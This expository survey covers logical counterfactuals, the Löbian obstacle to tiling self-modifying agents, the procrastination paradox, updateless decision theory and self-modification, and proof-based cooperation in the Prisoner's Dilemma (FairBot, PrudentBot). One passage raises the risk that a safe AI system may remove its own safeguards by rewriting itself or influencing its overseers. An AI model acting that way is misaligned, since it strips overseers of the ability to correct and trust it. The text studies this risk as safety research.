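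The objection is convincing for the five-and-ten problem, where step 4 relies on vacuous truth. It is less convincing for Troll Bridge, where no step relies on vacuous truth and the version with probabilities uses conditional expectations instead of the arrow. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which contains the mathematical example behind Troll Bridge, instead faults the proof for reasoning from the agent's action back to the successful proof search that must have caused it. This is valid logic, but the post calls it "causally backwards". In a causal model, one finds the effects of an action by cutting the links to its causes and following only its consequences. Logic has no accepted counterpart to that operation.

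Material implication is also hard to replace. The agent is a fixed program, so "A() = a" contradicts a mathematical fact for every action a but one. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover such logically impossible assumptions. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people seem able to reason from them. For example, we could say how internet encryption would suffer if P equalled NP, and this would still make sense even after someone proved that the two differ. But in classical logic everything follows from a false mathematical statement, and Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory general method for reasoning this way exists.

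Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. Roughly, a result counts as a counterfactual consequence of an action if PA has a short proof that the action leads to it and no comparably short proof that the action leads to its opposite. *A Counterexample* tests this idea on an agent choosing between a safe action that yields 5 and a risky action that yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes the risky action only if it finds a proof, within a length limit n, that the action yields 10. PA has a proof that the risky action yields 0, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that the action yields 10 must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take the action. Judged by proof length, the consequence of the risky action is therefore 0, which seems to be the wrong answer.

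In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests that agents should learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them. An agent's expectations about an action would have to be accurate when it takes that action, but they would not have to agree with every implication it can prove. An agent that had often crossed similar bridges safely could then expect to cross this one safely. A commenter objected that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence, since it can prove that crossing yields −10 and still expects +10. Demski accepts that crossing requires this, because an agent whose expectations follow every provable implication will fall for the troll's argument. On this view the agent isn't ignoring evidence about the bridge, because a proof of "if I cross, the payoff is −10" would count as such evidence only if implication were the right guide to what would happen.

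## The agent that cannot trust a successor who reasons as it does

The agent at Troll Bridge does not cross because it cannot prove that PA is consistent. The same inability causes more trouble when an agent has to judge another agent that also acts on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 MIRI draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes this problem. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no reason to remove it from itself or to leave it out of a successor. The name compares a line of successors to a floor covered with copies of one tile.

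Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that this matters for safety because an AI system that starts out safe may still want to remove its safeguards, either by rewriting itself or by influencing the people in charge of it. They ask the same question about people deciding whether to trust an AI, and about an AI deciding whether to let people modify it.

### The parent's missing step

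Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T, which consists of PA and a description of the agent's world. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that if the action is taken, the goal is achieved. One possible action is to build a successor that has the same theory and rule but a faster computer. The successor can also be the agent itself tomorrow, since an agent that leaves its own code running has in effect chosen its next version.

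The parent needs a proof that building the successor is safe. If it can foresee that the successor will do a certain act, it can look for a proof that this act is safe, just as it would for an act of its own. But a parent that could foresee everything would have little reason to build a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an argument that works without such foresight. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it impossible to write characters much more intelligent than the author. The parent has to reason about all the successor's possible acts at once:

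1. Suppose the successor does some act a.
2. By its rule, the successor has found a proof in T that a is safe.
3. Therefore a is safe.
4. This holds for every a, so whatever the successor does is safe, and so is building it.

Step 3 uses the implication □(a is safe) → (a is safe), and the parent needs it for every act the successor might perform. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for acts that T already proves safe. If T proved it for every act, T would prove every act safe, and the rule would exclude nothing. So the parent cannot complete the argument and does not build the successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

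If T is sound, everything the successor does is in fact safe, so the parent's refusal isn't due to a flaw in the successor. The parent would accept each act if it saw the proof, so the successor could submit its proofs one at a time for approval. But the parent would then have to check everything the successor does, and it could not check its own future decisions this way.

### Successors with weaker theories

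The parent can prove the missing implication if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be T, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "for every act a, if T₀ proves that a is safe, then a is safe". An agent that reasons in T₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in T₀. Adding the corresponding axiom about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. If T₀ is sound, so are the others.

But each generation uses up one level. An agent that starts with T₅ can have at most five generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before, and the T₀ agent cannot approve any successor of this kind. If the agent's own next decision counts as a successor, it could use up its levels within seconds. Starting above all the finite levels doesn't help. An agent whose theory combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can build a successor at any finite level, but only finitely many steps remain after that. The same holds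 for still higher starting points, which logicians index by infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### Constructions that do not run out

Under Benja Fallenstein's proposal, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same theory. In one version, we add to T a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. The agent performs an act only if T proves that the act is harmless for κ steps. We also give T the axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and T proves that an act is harmless for κ steps, then the act is harmless for κ − 1 steps.

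The parent can now approve a successor with the same theory and rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, building the successor takes one harmless step. The successor then does only what T proves harmless for κ steps, and the axiom implies that this is harmless for κ − 1 steps. Adding the building step gives κ harmless steps.

Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the axiom's conclusion is slightly weaker than the statement T proves. The axiom is also true for every value of κ, by induction. It is vacuously true when κ is 0. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T proves is true when κ is n, so the axiom is true when κ is n + 1. Since T's theorems hold for every value of κ, we can conclude, reasoning outside T, that the successors never do harm.

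The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself, because T does not even prove that κ is greater than 0. The method also needs a goal that we can count out in steps. For a goal such as "someone eventually finds a cure", the axiom gives only "if κ is greater than 0, then a proof of success implies success", which the agent cannot use without knowing that κ is greater than 0.

Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of sound theories, each proving the next consistent. Consistency is enough if the goal is that a certain kind of harm never occurs in a computable world. If the harm did occur, a theory containing PA could prove this by calculating the world's history up to that moment, so a theory that had also proved the act safe would be inconsistent.

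Let Tₙ be PA with the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Whether a particular n codes such a proof can be checked by calculation, and if it does not, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If set theory is consistent, the sequence never ends, but PA cannot prove that it never ends.

These theories are consistent if set theory is, although they may seem to support each other in a circle. Set theory proves that if some number codes a contradiction in set theory, the sequence ends there in plain PA, and every theory before that point is true. If T₀ were inconsistent, set theory could prove this too, and would conclude that no number codes such a contradiction. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory. The agent's trust in its successors still depends on a condition about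 set theory that has nothing to do with its world.

### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows what goes wrong under the stronger requirement that each theory prove the next one sound.

Infinitely many agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, face a button one after another. Their goal is for someone to press it, no matter when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and presses it otherwise. Agent n reasons in the theory Tₙ from the sequence just described, but we replace "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent" in each axiom with "whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves about the button is true". Agent n can then reason as follows.

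1. The next agent either presses the button or leaves it alone.
2. If it presses the button, a later agent has pressed it.
3. If it leaves the button alone, it has proved in Tₙ₊₁ that an agent after it will press the button.
4. What Tₙ₊₁ proves about the button is true, so an agent after it will press the button.
5. In both cases, some agent after agent n presses the button.

Agent n therefore does not press the button. Every other agent can find the same proof about the agents after it, so no agent ever presses it.

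The theories are consistent, by the same argument as before, but each proves that someone will press the button, which is false. A consistent theory can therefore prove false statements about the future. Each agent's proof relies on the next agent's, and there is no last agent whose action could make their shared conclusion true. A last agent could not prove that a successor would press the button, so it would press the button itself. A deadline thus solves the problem, but it also limits the number of successors, as the chain of weaker theories did.

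An agent whose theory is sound would not fail in this way, because the first agent would either press the button or have a correct proof that someone else will. The failure comes from the axiom that lets each agent rely on the next agent's proofs. The axiom overcomes the Löbian obstacle, which keeps an agent from trusting its successors enough to build them, but it also leads each agent to leave the task to the next, so the button is never pressed. This failure affects only goals that must be achieved at some time. A line of agents whose only goal is never to press the button would succeed.

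### Giving up self-knowledge

Löb's proof uses the condition D3, by which a theory that proves p also proves that it proves p. In logics of knowledge and belief, where □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", the counterpart of D3 is positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes p also believes that it believes p. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) removes positive introspection from these logics.

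The standard logics of belief combine positive introspection with the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction (⊥). Ahrenbach shows that this combination is inconsistent if the agent can reason about self-referential sentences. The axiom makes "if I believe ⊥, then ⊥" a theorem, and the agent believes all theorems. Löb's theorem for belief then implies that the agent believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. The standard logics of knowledge have a similar problem, because they assume that whatever the agent knows is true.

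Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes p only if it does not believe that it fails to know p. Ahrenbach rejects the more demanding condition that the agent believe that it knows p, because this would bring positive introspection back. The drawback of dropping it is that an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. An agent that reasons in PA cannot drop positive introspection, because a theory that can check proofs satisfies D3.

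Both of Ahrenbach's logics block Löb's theorem, but self-reference still makes their account of knowledge inconsistent. Both keep the axiom that what the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let ψ be the sentence "the agent does not know ψ". If the agent knew ψ, then ψ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know ψ, which is what ψ states. This proves ψ, so by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this argument in 1960 as the paradox of the knower. It does not use introspection, so dropping introspection does not block it. The argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

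### Why probabilities avoid the theorem

A designer who uses probabilities can weaken D3 slightly without giving it up. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason probabilistically, and Demski and colleagues start from this observation.

Suppose we replace "p is provable" with "the agent gives p a probability of at least 90%". An agent that gives p exactly 90% may not know its own probabilities precisely. It may be nearly certain only that it gives p more than 89.9%, or more than 89.99%. Löb's proof applies D3 to the self-referential sentence S and then needs the original 90% threshold again, so it fails if each step of self-knowledge lowers the threshold even slightly.

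A counterexample shows that no other proof of a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem could work either. Let F be a contradiction, and suppose the agent can prove that it gives "not F" more than 50% and that its probabilities for F and "not F" add up to 100%. It can then prove that it gives F less than 50%, so it can disprove "I give F at least 90%". It can therefore prove "if I give F at least 90%, then F", because the antecedent is false. The probabilistic version would then imply that the agent proves F. But F is a contradiction, so this version does not hold for any consistent agent of this kind. PA has no counterpart to the first step, because it can never prove that a contradiction has no proof.

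This removes a barrier to trust but doesn't show that an agent has grounds for trust. A 2013 post, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, introduced a way to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. It warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and had worked through the case of a self-modifying agent that used it.

### Agents that maximize expected utility

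Demski and colleagues offer what they call mathematical sketches of positive results. Their agents follow updateless decision theory and choose whatever has the highest expected utility under their prior beliefs. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix how the agent will respond to other observations.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that for every policy with self-modifications, there is one without them that looks the same from outside. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could make the same movements without changing its wiring, and later choose the actions the new wiring would have made it take. The second assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Without some assumption of this kind,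 no such theorem could hold, because the environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified.

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of the theory that selects the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π with the highest E(u | the agent's policy is π).

Under Policy Fairness, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy with self-modifications, because the matching policy without them is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent makes a single choice that covers every situation, so it never has to trust a later decision, but a realistic agent could not calculate all its future responses in advance.

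UDT 1.0, an earlier version, chooses a response only to the observation it has actually made:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | the agent responds to o with a).

This agent has to form expectations about its other choices, and those expectations can lead it to choose a worse outcome. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and someone tells it each time which try it is on. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, pressing red is worth 5r dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two-thirds. An agent like this would have good reason to rewrite itself as a UDT 1.1 agent.

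The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its actions, taken separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. Under this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did after some observation, so that its policy contained that action. By Policy Fairness, the matching policy without self-modifications would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the action this matching policy takes after the same observation, which is not a self-modification, would then look at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the strict preference.

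Demski and colleagues admit that the coordination assumption "plays too large a role". The theorem assumes that the agent considers its later choices good, which is nearly the same as the conclusion that the agent trusts them. The proof does not depend on how the agent makes its decisions.

A third theorem improves on this by allowing a self-modification to fix the response to only one other observation, and that response cannot be another self-modification. The agent doesn't know what it will do after that observation, only that it will follow the rule of UDT 1.0. It expects the rule to find the best available response, and no forced response can do better, so it gains nothing by self-modifying. This argument satisfies the Vingean principle, but it still needs a coordination assumption, though a narrower one.

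It also needs an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the agent must rate its later choice as highly as it would if it already knew the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error of up to ε, and the agent then never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. For that preference to disappear, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across the possible self-modifications.

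The proof-based parent needed the principle "if my successor proves an act safe, it is safe". The agent in the third theorem needs something like "if my later self judges an act best, it is about as good as I could wish". No theorem rules out this assumption, which is an advance over the first case. But Demski and colleagues have not shown that any agent with limited computing power would be justified in making it. They hope to build on logical induction, which gives an agent a form of trust in its own later beliefs.

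### Does it matter if no real system waits for proofs?

A common objection is that the obstacle affects only agents that nobody would build. People predict their own behaviour well enough without proofs, and programmers prove many facts about particular programs even though no algorithm can settle such questions for every program. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews current systems that modify their own prompts, code or weights. These systems typically evaluate a change by benchmark results or statistical estimates rather than by proof.

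One reply is that small risks add up. If each self-modification had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goal, a million of them would have about a 63% chance of corrupting it. Ordinary confidence is not enough for a long series of changes, and on this view only formal proofs provide the necessary certainty.

The reply shows that the risks must be very small, but not that they must be zero. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) control the total risk without formal proofs. They adapt the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change increases its expected utility. They replace the proof with a statistical test and cap the total risk of error across all updates. For example, the first update could have a 0.5% risk of error, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125% and so on, keeping the total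 below 1% however many updates followed. Later updates would then need stronger evidence. The guarantee depends on the tests remaining valid and covers only what they measure, so it does not rule out other harms.

The objection therefore shows that the obstacle is a poor forecast of how AI systems will fail, since an engineer can avoid Löb's theorem by not requiring proofs. It is less successful in answering the question behind the model, which is how to justify trust in decisions that nobody can foresee. Tests on past cases justify that trust only if future cases are similar enough, and a more capable successor may well act in situations that the tests did not include.

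### Recursive self-improvement papers from 2026

Several papers from 2026 discuss the obstacle or reach similar conclusions about self-improving systems, but most of their arguments do not depend on it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, mentions tiling agents only as background. It focuses on the risk that an update may change the mechanism that approves later updates, so that guarantees about the old mechanism no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem, the counterpart of the diagonal lemma for programs, to construct a program that simulates its own code in order to improve itself. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement.

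*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) cites the obstacle as related work and proves a different result, about an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that uses its own code to run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. So no gate that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

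The candidate q does the opposite of what the gate predicts, just as the chicken rule makes an agent do the opposite of what it has proved. The argument does not use Löb's theorem, and the resulting limit differs from the Löbian obstacle because a gate can be cautious and still useful. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that accepts an update only with a proof of improvement in a fixed, sound proof system. It never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. The Löbian obstacle would arise if this gate had to prove that a replacement gate using the same proof system would accept only improvements.

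Their result on repeated updates bears more directly on trust across generations. They construct a series of programs, each tested by a benchmark on 2k tasks with a time limit. The first program solves every task, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program fast enough to score on one more task but unable to solve another. Over k updates, the benchmark score rises from 0 to k, while the number of tasks the program can solve falls from 2k to k. Every approval is correct by the benchmark, yet the updates make the system worse, and the construction involves no self-reference.

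Two other papers rely on general limits of computation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given nontrivial property. The paper applies the theorem to whether a system stays safe after its next self-modification, and concludes that safety can be certified to persist automatically only in a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources has no general way to certify that it or a modified successor meets the paper's definition of general intelligence.

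These results concern procedures that must work for all programs. A parent does not need such a procedure, because it can choose a successor it can easily verify. The Löbian obstacle is harder to avoid this way, because it applies even to a single successor whose code the parent knows completely.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to conclude that a system cannot certify the general principle that whatever it proves is true. Gödel's second theorem would be enough, because the general principle also covers contradictions. The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model needs the principle only for statements about the safety of its successor's actions, and Löb's theorem is needed to show that the parent cannot certify even this narrower version.

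## Programs that cooperate because they can prove they will

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove in general that another such agent's conclusions are true. But it can sometimes prove what the other agent will do, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma this is enough for two programs to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is the main account of such programs. The work began at a MIRI workshop in 2013.

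With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players meet once and cannot observe each other, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate anyway, because they will reason the same way and so make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and thought the players only needed to know that they had similar abilities. This claim is controversial. Programs that read each other's source code have a much stronger basis for predicting each other.

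### Program equilibrium and exact copies

In the version for programs, each player chooses a program to submit. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are a program equilibrium because no program gets more than 1 against DefectBot.

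There are also cooperative equilibria. CliqueBot, which knows its own code by the same technique as a quine, follows this rule:

```
CliqueBot(X):
    if X is identical to CliqueBot's source code, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are unchanged, but a player who switches programs also changes the opponent's response.

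CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text, so adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each proposed CliqueBot's solution in the 1980s, Howard as a program in BASIC and McAfee as a formula in the theory of computable functions. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that these two programs would have defected against each other. Giving each program a list of acceptable opponents helps only if the programmers have anticipated one another.

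Testing what the opponent does would be better. A program could run the opponent's code, but if the opponent does the same, neither finishes unless they have some way to stop. A program can instead look for a proof about what the opponent does.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, cooperate
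    otherwise, defect
```

This search has no length limit, so an ordinary computer that found no proof would search forever. Barasz and colleagues therefore represent the programs as arithmetical formulas, though one can also imagine that each program has a halting oracle. DupocBot is a version that limits its search, so computers can run it.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it proves that the other does, which seems to create an infinite regress in which neither proof can start. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), most computer science graduate students guess that two copies of DupocBot defect, usually because they expect the proof search to fail like a program that keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory.

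Both FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this in an unpublished draft in 2012. The programs' code may differ as long as both follow FairBot's rule. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. If B has a proof, the first FairBot cooperates, so PA proves □B → A. Likewise, PA proves □A → B.
2. Putting these together, PA proves that if A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true.
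3. A proof of "A and B" can be extended to a proof of A and to a proof of B, and PA can verify this.
4. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. There is no regress because a proof about a program does not have to follow the program's steps. The sentence □A describes the outcome of the second FairBot's entire search without running it. If the two programs are identical, A and B are the same sentence and PA proves A ↔ □A, so "FairBot cooperates with itself" is a Henkin sentence.

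Two copies of FairBot cooperate because FairBot responds to a proof of cooperation, even though the equivalence A ↔ □A would also hold if A were false and had no proof. The opposite program defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. The same five steps show that two copies of this program defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* proves this for the version with limited proofs, a result that also surprises people who expect the proof search to fail.

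### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so whenever FairBot cooperates, X does too.

Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium in which each gets 2. If one player switches to another program and the remaining FairBot cooperates, the new program also cooperates and again gets 2. If FairBot defects, the new program gets at most 1.

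Consistency of the proof system alone would not protect FairBot from exploitation. Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in the consistent system PA + □⊥, where □⊥ is the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and plays against an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The system proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects because PA is consistent.

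Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as both systems prove every theorem of some shared system in which the Löbian argument works. Barasz and colleagues note that the two proof systems can even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that searches in PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that searches in PA with the axiom that PA is consistent.

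### Calculating the outcome with provability logic

It would be tedious to find a new proof for every pair of programs. The logic GL makes the calculation mechanical. Its formulas consist of ⊤ (true), ⊥ (false), variables, the usual connectives and □. By Solovay's theorem, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the variables with arithmetical sentences. If FB(X) stands for "FairBot cooperates with X" and X(FB) for "X cooperates with FairBot", then FairBot's rule is

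FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

If X also acts on proofs, X(FB) has its own equation, and the outcome of the match has to satisfy both equations. The modal fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. If every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula ψ that doesn't contain p such that GL proves ψ ↔ F(ψ). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent, and an algorithm can find one. For example, the Henkin sentence solves p ↔ □p and is equivalent in GL to ⊤, while the Gödel sentence solves p ↔ ¬□p and is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Without the box, a solution might not exist or might not be unique. No sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p, and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p.

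The diagonal lemma supplies sentences that satisfy such equations. The theorem shows that the solution is also unique up to equivalence, so the equations determine what the programs do. *A primer on provability logic* states the theorem for several equations at once, as is needed for a match between two different programs.

Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if a formula of this kind describes its behaviour. The formula may refer to what the opponent does against the program itself or against simpler modal agents, but only inside boxes. FairBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot are all modal agents. When two modal agents meet, the outcome depends only on their formulas, so changing the programming language or adding comments makes no difference. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even when they behave the same way.

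### Working out a match level by level

We can find the solution for modal agents by assigning each sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence □p is true at a level if p is true at every lower level, and the other connectives work as usual. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every sentence of the form □p is true there. Since the programs' equations mention other actions only inside boxes, the values at each level depend only on those at lower levels. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value for each program is what it does.

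In the table, C means that the first program named cooperates and D that it defects.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| DefectBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |

Let p mean that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Their equation is p ↔ □p. At level 0, □p is true, so they cooperate. At each higher level, □p is true because they cooperate at every level below, so they cooperate there too.

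Against DefectBot, FairBot's equation is FB(DB) ↔ □⊥. At level 0, □⊥ is true, so FairBot cooperates. From level 1 on, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0, so FairBot defects.

Level 0 is the case where PA is inconsistent. PA would then prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate. This case does not occur, but PA cannot prove that it doesn't. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A sentence about a match is provable in PA if it is true at every level, and in PA+n if it is true from level n on. The table therefore shows that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not.

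The levels are a simple case of Kripke semantics, in which logicians evaluate modal formulas at a set of possible worlds. LaVictoire and colleagues report using this approach to write a program that calculates such matches. Deciding what GL proves can be hard for long formulas, but these agents' formulas are short.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues introduced PrudentBot to correct this:

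```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot
        and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot,
        cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

The added condition excludes opponents that cooperate even with DefectBot. CooperateBot is one of these, so PrudentBot defects against it. Like FairBot, PrudentBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

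PrudentBot has to use PA+1 to test how its opponent treats DefectBot. The table compares PrudentBot with a variant that uses PA for both conditions.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
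| PA-only variant against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PA-only variant against FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PA-only variant against itself | C | D | D | D | D |

When the PA-only variant meets a copy of itself, it needs a PA-proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, but not at level 0, so PA has no such proof. The test fails at level 1, and the variant defects there and at every higher level. The same happens against FairBot, which also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0.

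To prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, one has to prove that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. This amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, by Gödel's second theorem. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that both programs defect against DefectBot. PA proves that PA+1 proves this, so PA proves that either program passes the test as an opponent. For two PrudentBots, the equation then reduces to p ↔ □p, and they cooperate, as two FairBots do.

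The test can use a stronger system than PA+1, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. This adds no risk, because PrudentBot's safety depends only on the other condition.

Barasz and colleagues respond to the objection that defecting against CooperateBot is unfair by noting that it is tempting to think of these programs as people. In their example, someone with a cold could cooperate with the virus by going out and spreading it, in return for the virus not mutating into something worse. This can formally be a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends. They add that someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would have different payoffs, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This answers the objection for the game as defined, since the payoffs already include whatever concern a player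 has for the other.

A weakness of PrudentBot is that it tests only how the opponent treats DefectBot, when the aim is to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. Suppose the opponent cooperates with DefectBot but otherwise follows FairBot's rule. PrudentBot defects, so the opponent finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and both get 1. FairBot would have cooperated with this opponent and got 2.

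Barasz and colleagues prove that to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent must refer to a third program. Suppose the agent considers only how its opponent treats it. If the agent and FairBot cooperate with each other, PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, and so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent then has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot, namely that the opponent provably cooperates, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

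### No best program

No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues hoped for a better result among modal agents but found three obstacles.

If two modal agents ever behave differently towards a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online encyclopedia article, states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, but this is too strong. A program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot.

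Another obstacle is that modal agents cannot detect every weakness in an opponent. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot, but no modal agent can, because modal agents treat JustBot and FairBot alike.

Finally, every modal agent is limited in what it can predict. WaitFairBot, which has a version for each number K, cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, so this rule is almost the same as FairBot's. But PA+K cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

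They left open whether some natural standard of optimality avoids these obstacles. A later comment on the Arbital article judges that the evidence is against any "deeply useful" one. Part of the difficulty is that a program's success depends on which programs the other players submit. Barasz and colleagues expect programs like FairBot and PrudentBot to be more common than TrollBot or JustBot, but they cannot justify this formally.

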